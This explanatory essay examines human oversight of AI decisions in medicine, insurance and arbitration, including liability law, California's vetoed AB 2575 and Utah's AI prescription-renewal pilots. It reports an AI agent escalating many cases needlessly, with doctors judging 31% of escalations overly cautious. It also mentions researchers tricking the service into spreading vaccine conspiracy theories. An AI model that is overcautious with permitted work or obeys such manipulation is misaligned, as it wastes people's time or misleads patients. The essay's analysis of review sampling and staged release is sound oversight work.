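Changing one input is the most direct way to test whether a factor matters, but few reviewers have the software or time to do this for every case. A lender could build the two or three most useful tests into the screen and leave wider searches to auditors. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search by having a language model propose factors to test, though their method still misses any factor that neither the model nor a person proposes. It also doesn't show whether a factor is improper. For example, a hospital might reasonably hire more Spanish speakers, even if the model's reasoning never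 mentioned language.

An interpretable model's explanation is faithful because the rule a reviewer reads is the rule that produced the result. But the apartment-price experiments showed that an interpretable model does not make reviewers pay attention. A short rule probably helps them more than a long table of weights, because they can check one or two inputs against the file.

The claim "no record of physiotherapy" is hard for the insurer's doctor to check because it is about something missing, and a link can only take her to a letter that the agent read. The agent could instead list the pages from which it extracted no text. That list would include the physiotherapist's scanned letter, which the doctor could then open.

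## Who is liable for overriding or for failing to override

A reviewer who finds good evidence against a recommendation may still hesitate to override it, because her employer could discipline her or a patient could sue her if she is wrong. Most lawsuits against doctors are for negligence. To win one, a patient must generally show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused harm. Neither following nor overriding a software recommendation is negligent in itself.

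### The four cases

Suppose a hospital's AI recommends a dose of a blood thinner for each patient, and the doctor can accept or change it.

| | The recommended dose was right | The recommended dose was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | The dose does no harm, so there is nothing to sue over | The patient is harmed, and the doctor is liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the error |
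| Doctor overrides it | The patient is harmed, and the doctor is liable if a competent doctor would have kept the dose | The doctor prevents the harm, so there is nothing to sue over |

A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation of a wrong dose can say that the hospital chose the system and that her colleagues would have accepted the dose too. If she rejects a correct dose, the patient's lawyer can show the jury a log of the recommendation and her decision to override it. If she corrects a wrong dose, nobody sues her, but the correction often goes unnoticed. Following the AI therefore tends to feel safer, at least when it recommends ordinary care.

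A doctor who gives an unusual dose because an AI proposed it has departed from standard care, and a jury may not accept the AI's advice as an excuse. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded that the law encouraged doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Using AI this way wastes much of its value, since it helps most when it is right about something the doctor would have missed. The standard of care can also change, and once most hospitals rely on a tool, ignoring it may become negligent.

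Lawsuits matter less in some other professions. Judges and arbitrators are generally immune from suits over their decisions, so the bail judges in Albright's study risked public blame but not damages. If the patient with the slipped disc gets her insurance through an American employer, federal law generally lets her recover the refused benefit but not compensation for the harm the delay caused.

### What mock jurors decide

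In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) tested whether jurors would punish doctors for following AI advice. According to HealthExec, they recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults and showed each person one of four scenarios. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every scenario, the patient was harmed.

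Doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care faced less blame than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected AI advice to give nonstandard care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection. The researchers concluded that fear of lawsuits is unlikely to keep doctors from using AI and may even encourage them to use it.

In a later experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises the experiment. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

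| What participants learned about the AI | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were clearly more likely to hold radiologists liable if the radiologists had disagreed with a correct AI than if they had used no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not significantly affect liability unless participants also learned how rarely the AI was wrong. Telling participants the AI's false-alarm rate reduced findings of liability a lot in the bleed case and much less in the cancer case. A hospital that measures how often its AI errs therefore gives its doctors some defence when an override goes wrong.

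These figures give a rough idea of how far legal fear could distort a decision. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a probability p that the AI is wrong, the harm from a mistake would be equally serious either way, and every harmed patient sues. Using the bleed figures, her chance of losing a lawsuit is 0.729(1 − p) if she overrides and 0.5p if she follows. Overriding is legally safer only if

p > 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.5) ≈ 0.59

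For the patient, overriding is better once p passes 0.5. A doctor who is 55% sure that the AI is wrong would protect herself by following it. At 90%, overriding is better for both her and her patient. This fits the advice of Alexander Stremitzer, who co-wrote the 2020 study. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* quotes him as saying that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm.

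Jurors also care about how the doctor used the AI. In a follow-up by Bernstein's team, participants considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than when she had read it once. In the heart-sound trial, judging before seeing the AI's result did not make final answers more accurate. Jurors may therefore reward hospitals for a procedure that takes more time without making patients much safer.

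All of this evidence comes from people responding to short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before trial.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system often takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the operator's expense.

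*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary by Htin from Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*, applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver had been watching a show on her phone and eventually pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that comes from watching a system that nearly always works. Uber had not designed the software to alert the driver when the car needed to brake.

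Htin sees the same problem in public administration. A social worker may be blamed for ignoring the data if they override a risk score and a child is hurt, or for enforcing the score's bias if they follow it.

The insurer's doctor could be in a similar position. Her name is on the refusal, but a manager gave her forty seconds per file and an engineer built the scanner software that failed to read the letter. Elish's idea explains why blaming only the doctor would be unfair. It doesn't determine how much blame she deserves, and a professional who had plenty of time and never opened the file could use it as an excuse.

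### Who had effective control

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar, offers a test for such cases in a 2026 paper on Spanish and French law. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), liability should depend on whether the person could really control the process and whether she used that control. The paper sets four conditions, which would apply to the insurer's doctor roughly as follows:

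1. She has access to the relevant information, including the hospital file as well as the agent's summary.
2. She has a functional understanding of the system, so she knows, for example, that it can miss scanned pages.
3. She has a real possibility of contradicting it, which she lacks if she has no time to disagree or her employer punishes her for doing so.
4. She has effective power to intervene, so that her decision to approve the operation actually stops the refusal letter.

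Silva Urdaneta treats records as evidence of control rather than part of it. A perfect log of the doctor's clicks would not make up for having only forty seconds per file, but it could help her prove how little time she had.

Even if the oversight was poor, the patient must show that it caused the harm, which can be difficult. Suppose a radiologist had no time to check an AI's all-clear, and the missed tumour cost the patient €200,000. If radiologists with enough time catch 40% of such errors, this one would probably have missed the tumour even with enough time. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the patient would recover nothing. The doctrine of loss of chance, which Silva Urdaneta would use where appropriate, compensates for the lost chance of catching the tumour. In a simple version, the patient would get 40% of the loss, or €80,000. Tests with planted errors could show what percentage radiologists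 catch when they have enough time.

The doctor's lack of control also does not automatically make the employer or the developer liable. A court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered. Silva Urdaneta thinks that the AI Act's oversight rules may help a court decide what reasonable care requires, but that breaking them does not establish liability by itself.

National rules on employers' liability can change who pays. A French employee who acts within the limits of her job is generally not personally liable to the victim, who sues the employer instead. In Spain, the victim can sue both, and the employer can escape liability by proving that it took proper care. A French court is therefore less likely than a Spanish one to make a doctor pay for harm caused by conditions her employer set.

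### Pricing the precaution

Htin would assign responsibility with a formula from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose one in 1,000 of the hospital's dose recommendations is dangerously wrong, and each wrong dose that reaches a patient does $200,000 of harm on average. The expected loss is $200 per recommendation. A doctor's time costs $150 an hour.

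| Check | Cost per recommendation | Share of errors caught | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-second glance | $1.67 | 5% | $10 |
| A four-minute review | $10 | 40% | $80 |
| A specialist recalculates the dose | $120 | 90% | $180 |

Each check prevents more harm than it costs, but a court should compare each with the next cheaper one. Moving from a glance to a four-minute review costs $8.33 more and prevents another $70 of harm, so the hospital owes its patients the longer review. Moving from that review to a specialist costs another $110 but prevents only $100 more harm, so the hospital need not pay for it. If managers allowed only 40 seconds, the formula suggests that the hospital was negligent rather than the doctor, since she could not have given herself more time.

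The developer may be able to prevent more harm for less money. Suppose that spending $500,000 a year to make the software withhold a dose when a kidney test is missing would prevent half the errors. At a million recommendations a year, the developer would spend 50 cents per recommendation to prevent $100 of expected harm. Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

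If a tool detects tumours from patterns that people cannot see, the doctor's burden of verifying its output is effectively infinite, and the formula cannot usefully determine her liability. Htin therefore proposes that the law define the burden through specific duties. Organisations that use AI would have to design the reviewer's job around human abilities and train reviewers for the system's failures. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show that they had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures, which would also improve estimates of P.

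Some of these duties might not achieve their purpose. Htin would find a breach of duty where a high-stakes black box lacks aids such as displays of what the model prioritised, but in Xu's dermatology experiment, heat maps made laypeople no better at rejecting wrong advice. Records that a developer followed a standard also do not show that reviewers catch errors. A court could ask what share of errors reviewers catch, as in the example.

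### California's AB 2575

In 2026, California nearly changed the incentives for following and overriding AI output. Assembly member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 after health workers told her that their bosses expected them to follow AI output. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, she calls this a "double bind", because workers got the blame if they followed a wrong output and risked retaliation if they overrode it.

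The bill's latest text, published by CalMatters, would bar employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on" her decision to override clinical AI or rely on it. She would still have to meet the standard of care and follow her employer's written policies, except any policy of always deferring to the AI. She could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could order temporary relief and issue citations.

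AB 2575 would also have barred developers and hospitals from arguing that a worker's failure to override was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's own fault and the harm. Defendants can sometimes escape liability with this argument. Under the bill, a developer whose software recommended ten times the right dose could not have escaped liability by arguing that the nurse who failed to stop the dose was such a cause.

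California already bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously, a rule discussed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). With both rules in force, a developer could not have escaped liability by blaming the AI or its user. It could still have shown that it had taken reasonable precautions or that others shared the fault, so a jury could have assigned part of the blame to the nurse.

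An earlier version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), would also have let staff ask how a system generated its outputs, how its developer validated it and what its known limits were. Legislators later dropped those duties, but a worker without that information may lack the functional understanding that Silva Urdaneta requires.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1979. According to Azra Bihorac's essay on Nonalgorithmic, he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The message did not mention the limit on blaming workers who fail to override, so it is unclear from the message whether he opposed that part. Johnson reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for that year, and that both vetoed bills concerned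 health workers.

Newsom's objection has some merit. Under the text, the Commissioner did not have to make a final finding on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But an employer would usually say that it had disciplined the worker for poor care, and the Commissioner could hardly test that claim without assessing the care. The objection does not apply to the liability provision, because courts would have enforced it. A legislator could reintroduce that provision alone.

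### Protecting bad overrides

Hospitals, doctors' groups and insurers made a broader objection in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026). They said the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override AI and would expose a hospital to liability if it disciplined a worker or used peer review in response to a harmful override. The worry is legitimate, because studies of bail judges show that professionals can override good advice often and for poor reasons.

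Ortega replied that health workers would still have to follow the standard of care. The text supports her, because if a nurse ignored a correct warning and gave a dangerous dose, the hospital could discipline her for the dose and would not be acting "solely" on the override. The word "solely" also weakens the protection for good overrides, because an employer that wants to punish a nurse for slowing down the ward can often find another reason.

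The hospitals' coalition also argued, in a California Hospital Association alert to the Assembly, that a facility would always be liable, whatever the clinician decided. That exaggerated the latest text, which let the facility contest causation and argue that others were at fault.

A hospital could distinguish good overrides from bad ones without a new law by judging them on what the clinician knew at the time. If clinicians had to record a specific reason for each override, the hospital could promise not to punish anyone whose reason was sound, even if the patient did badly. Peer reviewers could still examine the reasons and correct clinicians who keep overriding on weak grounds. For the review to be fair, they would also have to examine cases in which a clinician followed wrong AI advice.

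### What the hospital and the developer owe

A patient can often sue the hospital as well as the doctor. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and a hospital may itself be negligent if it buys an untested system or gives doctors too little time to review its recommendations. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) observes that liability affects the physicians who decide whether to follow AI advice, the hospitals that choose the tools, and the developers who create them.

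American patients find it harder to sue the developer. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not negligent, but American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A maker of drugs or medical devices can also usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. If courts apply that rule to AI, a developer that tells doctors about its system's weaknesses will shift much of the responsibility to them.

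The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a patient injured by a defective system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the patient needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, which covers products placed on the market after that date.

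The Directive also resembles the liability provision that California did not enact. A manufacturer is no less liable to the patient because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If defective software recommends a tenfold overdose and the doctor fails to notice, the patient can claim the full loss from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

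This protection covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. An applicant who loses a job or a loan because of defective software cannot claim for that loss under the Directive. The Directive also doesn't cover a doctor's own negligence or a hospital's poor staffing, so a patient harmed by a rushed review would still have to prove fault under national law if the software was sound.

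## Whether review before execution can keep pace with AI agents

Reviews are often rushed because an organization employs too few reviewers. Suppose an insurer's AI agent makes 2,000 recommendations a day, and a doctor needs ten minutes to review each one properly. The reviews would take about 333 hours a day, so the insurer would need about 42 doctors working eight hours each without breaks. If it employs only three, they have about 43 seconds for each file.

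A small shortage of staff causes delays instead. Forty reviewers can finish 1,920 files a day, which leaves 80 for the next morning. After 25 working days, 2,000 files are waiting, and each new decision takes about a day longer. The extra day may not matter for a routine claim, but it could harm a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets. The insurer can double the agent's output by buying more computing power, but hiring twice as many doctors would take much longer.

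### Reviewing everything, a sample or only the hard cases

Suppose 2% of the agent's recommendations, or 40 a day, are wrong. A ten-minute review catches 40% of errors, and a glance catches 5%. The agent escalates 15% of its cases, and these contain half its errors.

| Design | Files reviewed per day | Reviewers needed | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, ten minutes each | 2,000 | 42 | 16 |
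| Everything, about 43 seconds each | 2,000 | 3 | 2 |
| A random 10%, ten minutes each | 200 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Only escalated cases, ten minutes each | 300 | 7 | 8 |
| Escalated cases and 80 others chosen at random | 380 | 8 | 8 |

Reviewing only escalated cases needs a sixth of the staff that full review does and catches half as many errors. Nobody reviews the other 20 errors, such as the refusal of the patient with the slipped disc, because the agent did not flag those decisions as doubtful.

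Reviewing the 80 random files catches almost no additional errors, but it lets the insurer estimate how often the agent is wrong when it appears confident. Without that estimate, the insurer couldn't tell whether a month with fewer escalations meant that the agent had improved or that it had stopped detecting its mistakes.

The insurer could also choose which files to review by what is at stake. If 300 of the 2,000 recommendations are refusals, doctors could review every refusal while the agent executes the approvals, an arrangement Mello and colleagues favour. This also takes seven reviewers, and it doesn't rely on the agent to detect its own errors.

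Staged release starts with review of everything and moves towards escalation and sampling as the system's record accumulates. Utah is trying this with prescriptions.

### How Utah's prescription agent works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for a company so that the state can see how a product performs. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI agent in Utah to renew prescriptions. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

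The agent may renew about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and some blood thinners. Controlled substances are off the list. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
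2. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
3. It asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates. It must escalate if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient may be having complications. She can also ask for a doctor at any point.
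5. In the first phase, a doctor approves the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In later phases, the agent sends it without waiting.
6. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The agreement sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients, as first agreed | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
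| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts of these numbers differ. Medical Economics reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients overall. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says the state later changed the rule, so that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Neither version required 250 reviews for each patient.

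Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. The agreement, however, requires doctors to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in that phase, and sampling begins only in phase three. The state's list of changes to the contract includes no reduction in phase two reviews, so the agreement is the more reliable source.

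Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even in phases where the doctor may not see the case until later, if at all. The state tells patients that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But in the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. The promise protects doctors from discipline for decisions they did not control, but it also weakens one argument for the human signature, that it identifies someone the licensing authorities can hold to account.

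### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious.

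For every 1,000 requests, that means roughly:

| What the agent did | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Escalated to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 were overly cautious |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, as Fierce Healthcare notes, though the state has since begun an independent review. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Counting every renewal that either doctor accepted raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. This procedure could only raise the rate, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A fairer test would also send the second doctor a random sample of the renewals the first had accepted.

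The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. A doctor can notice from that information that a kidney test is missing, but she can't discover that the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay. The 91% figure is therefore better evidence of how well the agent reasoned than of whether its facts were complete.

State of Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a high required agreement rate may be unrealistic. Legion Health, a second company in the state's programme, renews psychiatric drugs under an agreement that requires more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic would have failed the first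 test on either of its figures, but its own agreement requires only that agreement rates be measured and sets no minimum. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, so a doctor employed by the company would know that each objection might delay the company's release from full review.

Overcaution takes up doctors' time. At 2,000 requests a day, the agent would escalate 560, about 174 of them unnecessarily. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would occupy almost four doctors. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state said it was in no hurry for that. It was right to be cautious, because lowering the threshold for approval may also let through some of the 193 requests that did need a doctor.

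The state also says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. This is hard to reconcile with the service Medical Economics described in January. Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal, and patients whose requests the AI did not clear could see a doctor by video for free. Each avoided escalation would therefore save the company some of a doctor's time.

### What 250 clean cases prove

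Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors at all. If the true error rate is e, the chance of such a run is (1 − e)²⁵⁰. The highest error rate that still gives a clean run at least a 5% chance is the solution to

(1 − e)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

which is about 1.2%. At 95% confidence, then, the agent could still be making 12 errors in every 1,000 renewals. At 2,000 renewals a day, that would be 24 errors a day.

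A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean cases.

| Clean cases in a row | Error rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 28 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row shows why Utah's change to its 250 rule matters. If the agreement's original 250 cases had been spread evenly over nine groups of medicines, each group would have had about 28. Finding no errors in 28 blood thinner renewals would be compatible with an error rate of about 10%. Requiring 250 cases in each group lowers the error rate compatible with a clean record to 1.2% per group, but increases the total number of reviews from 250 to 2,250.

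The calculation assumes that doctors notice every error. If they catch only 40%, a run of 250 cases with no errors found is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the earlier ones, which can stop being true when the company updates its model or adds drugs. According to TechTarget, Mello calls this second problem "scope creep" in her commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026). Once an institution has accepted a system, she warns, the vendor may be able to change it considerably with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

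Review in phase three could easily miss a fault that affects only a few people. Suppose an update makes the agent miss a dangerous drug interaction for ten patients in a month. A random 5% sample has a 60% chance of including none of them. Doctronic could improve the odds by sampling more heavily from drugs that can do serious harm. The agreement also calls for a language model to review every patient interaction. The model can keep pace with any volume, but it may miss the same things as the agent.

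### The licensing board's objection

In a letter to the state on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, since a doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, or decide that the drug no longer helps. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

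The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but the board's role is advisory. Officials said that several medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch, and that a suspension was unnecessary because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal in phase one.

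That answers the board's worry about patients in April but not its objection to the design, which removes the doctor's prior approval in phase two. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, made the same point in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, asking it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

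The state's best argument is that prescription renewals often get little scrutiny even without AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of renewals with little individual review, and that a Utah pharmacist may give some patients an emergency 30-day supply without asking a doctor. If many renewals already get so little review, the board was comparing the agent with a standard that ordinary practice often fails to meet. Some patients also have no doctor to ask, and the memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah lack a regular primary care provider.

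According to the memorandum, the agent can see from Surescripts which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney tests, blood pressure readings or a hospital's reasons for stopping a drug. Officials concede that this matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. They still recommended that Doctronic encourage, rather than require, patients to share their medical records or accept a free telehealth appointment, partly because the pilot's drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most.

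The same document weakens that argument by proposing extra checks for drugs still on the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would need recent laboratory results on file and a doctor's appointment at about 90 days. The state also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and has since done so.

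Relations between the board and the state have improved. The board now has a working group that meets with the AI office to discuss proposals, and the independent evaluation addresses a criticism Mello made in March. But her concern about preventive care remains. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring a patient in, and may then find a problem unrelated to the drug. A count of renewal errors would not include problems missed because a patient didn't come in.

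The pilot's safety record is encouraging but short. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page includes a status report from about three months in, when the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The state did not yet have solid evidence of benefits. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), security researchers had tricked the system behind the service into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories. Officials replied that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

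Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so all these results come from a period when a doctor approved every renewal. They are not evidence of how well review after the fact protects patients.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah allowed a more ambitious use of AI before the Doctronic pilot had finished. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported in October that Nolla Health may use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The service is for adults with non-severe acne and can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments. The AI examines the patient's medical details and photographs of their face, then chooses from pre-approved treatments.

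By this account, a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week. The state's page describes stricter terms for pilots of this type. Two independent doctors approve each prescription at first, and the company may apply to move on only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the software to block the request or hand it to a person. In the final stage, doctors audit at least 10% of cases every month.

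The difference between the two accounts matters because, even after 100 cases in a row without an error, an error rate of 3% is still plausible. That rate may be tolerable for an acne cream, since a rash usually heals once the patient stops using the cream. The state says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Nolla's narrow list of treatments fits that policy better than Doctronic's list, which includes blood thinners.

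A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot.

Oversight bodies have a workload problem too. In slides for the licensing board, the state asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. In October it also agreed with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others that they would try out AI tools and share the results, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Someone must read and audit each pilot's monthly reports. If the office falls behind, it will be tempted to rely on the companies'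 summaries, much as a hurried doctor relies on the agent's summaries.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association divides review between the parties and a human arbitrator. It introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties had agreed to settle on documents alone. Both sides must consent to its use. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check the summary and can correct it before the system analyses the dispute. A human arbitrator then reviews the analysis and the resulting draft award, corrects any errors and issues the final decision.

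The parties' check is the cleverest part of this design because the parties know the facts better than any reviewer, have a strong reason to read carefully, and do so before the system has reached a conclusion that might influence them. It also takes little of the arbitrator's time. An insurer could copy it by sending the hospital the treatment history that the insurer's agent has extracted. In the slipped disc case, the surgeon's office would probably have noticed that six weeks of physiotherapy were missing, and the insurer's doctor would not have received the faulty recommendation.

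This check works less well when one side is ill, has no lawyer or doesn't understand the summary. It also covers only facts and arguments, so the human arbitrator has to find any error in applying the contract. Automation bias could do the most harm there, because the arbitrator's checks of the analysis and the draft are not independent. An arbitrator who has accepted a flawed analysis is likely to accept a draft that follows from it.

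The association could test how well arbitrators check drafts by recording how often they change one and whether they change its reasoning, the amount awarded or the winner. A very low rate might mean that the drafts were good or that arbitrators were not checking them carefully, and the association would need to plant errors in drafts of old, closed cases to tell which. Records of arbitrators' changes would also help defend an award against the objection that succeeded in ARIHQ v Santé Québec, that the arbitrator had handed over his judgement.

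### Choosing what to hold back

A person doesn't need to approve every step an agent takes. Sending a prescription to the pharmacy affects the patient, but looking it up changes nothing. An insurer can let its agent collect records, compare them with the coverage rule and draft a letter without approval, then require a person to approve sending the letter if the decision would be hard to reverse, such as refusing an operation.

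Reversibility depends partly on design. Supplying a drug for 30 days rather than 90 limits how long an error can last. Holding approved letters until the evening gives a supervisor time to withdraw a bad batch. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards, as in Utah's second phase, protects patients much better within an hour than within a month, but it can't undo a dose already taken.

The earlier steps should still be open to inspection. Doctronic's agreement requires it to log every decision point in the AI system, so a doctor or auditor can trace an error back to, say, a misread label. The company must also report each month how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't have to record how long each doctor spent on a case or which information the doctor opened. Without those records, the state can't tell a careful approval from a three-second one, yet the rate of approval is the main evidence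 it will use to decide whether to reduce review.

Staged release also needs a way to return to fuller review. For pilots such as Nolla's, the state says that a company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and that this immediately restores full review by doctors. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time. A trigger that depends on serious harm takes effect only after the harm has occurred, so it makes sense to add one based on the sample.

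Suppose careful reviewers check 100 random decisions a month and normally find that 1% are wrong. The insurer could restore full review whenever they find four or more errors in a month. If the error rate is still 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, reviewers would find enough errors to trigger full review within the first month about 74% of the time. A threshold of three would detect the change sooner but cause about four times as many false alarms.

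An insurer can restore full review only if it has enough reviewers. One that has cut its staff from 42 reviewers to eight can review 384 files a day, so it would have to limit its agent to that many recommendations, down from 2,000, until engineers found the fault. Managers will be reluctant to do that in a busy week. The insurer could prepare by keeping a list of trained doctors it can call on and by deciding which cases go first and which can wait.
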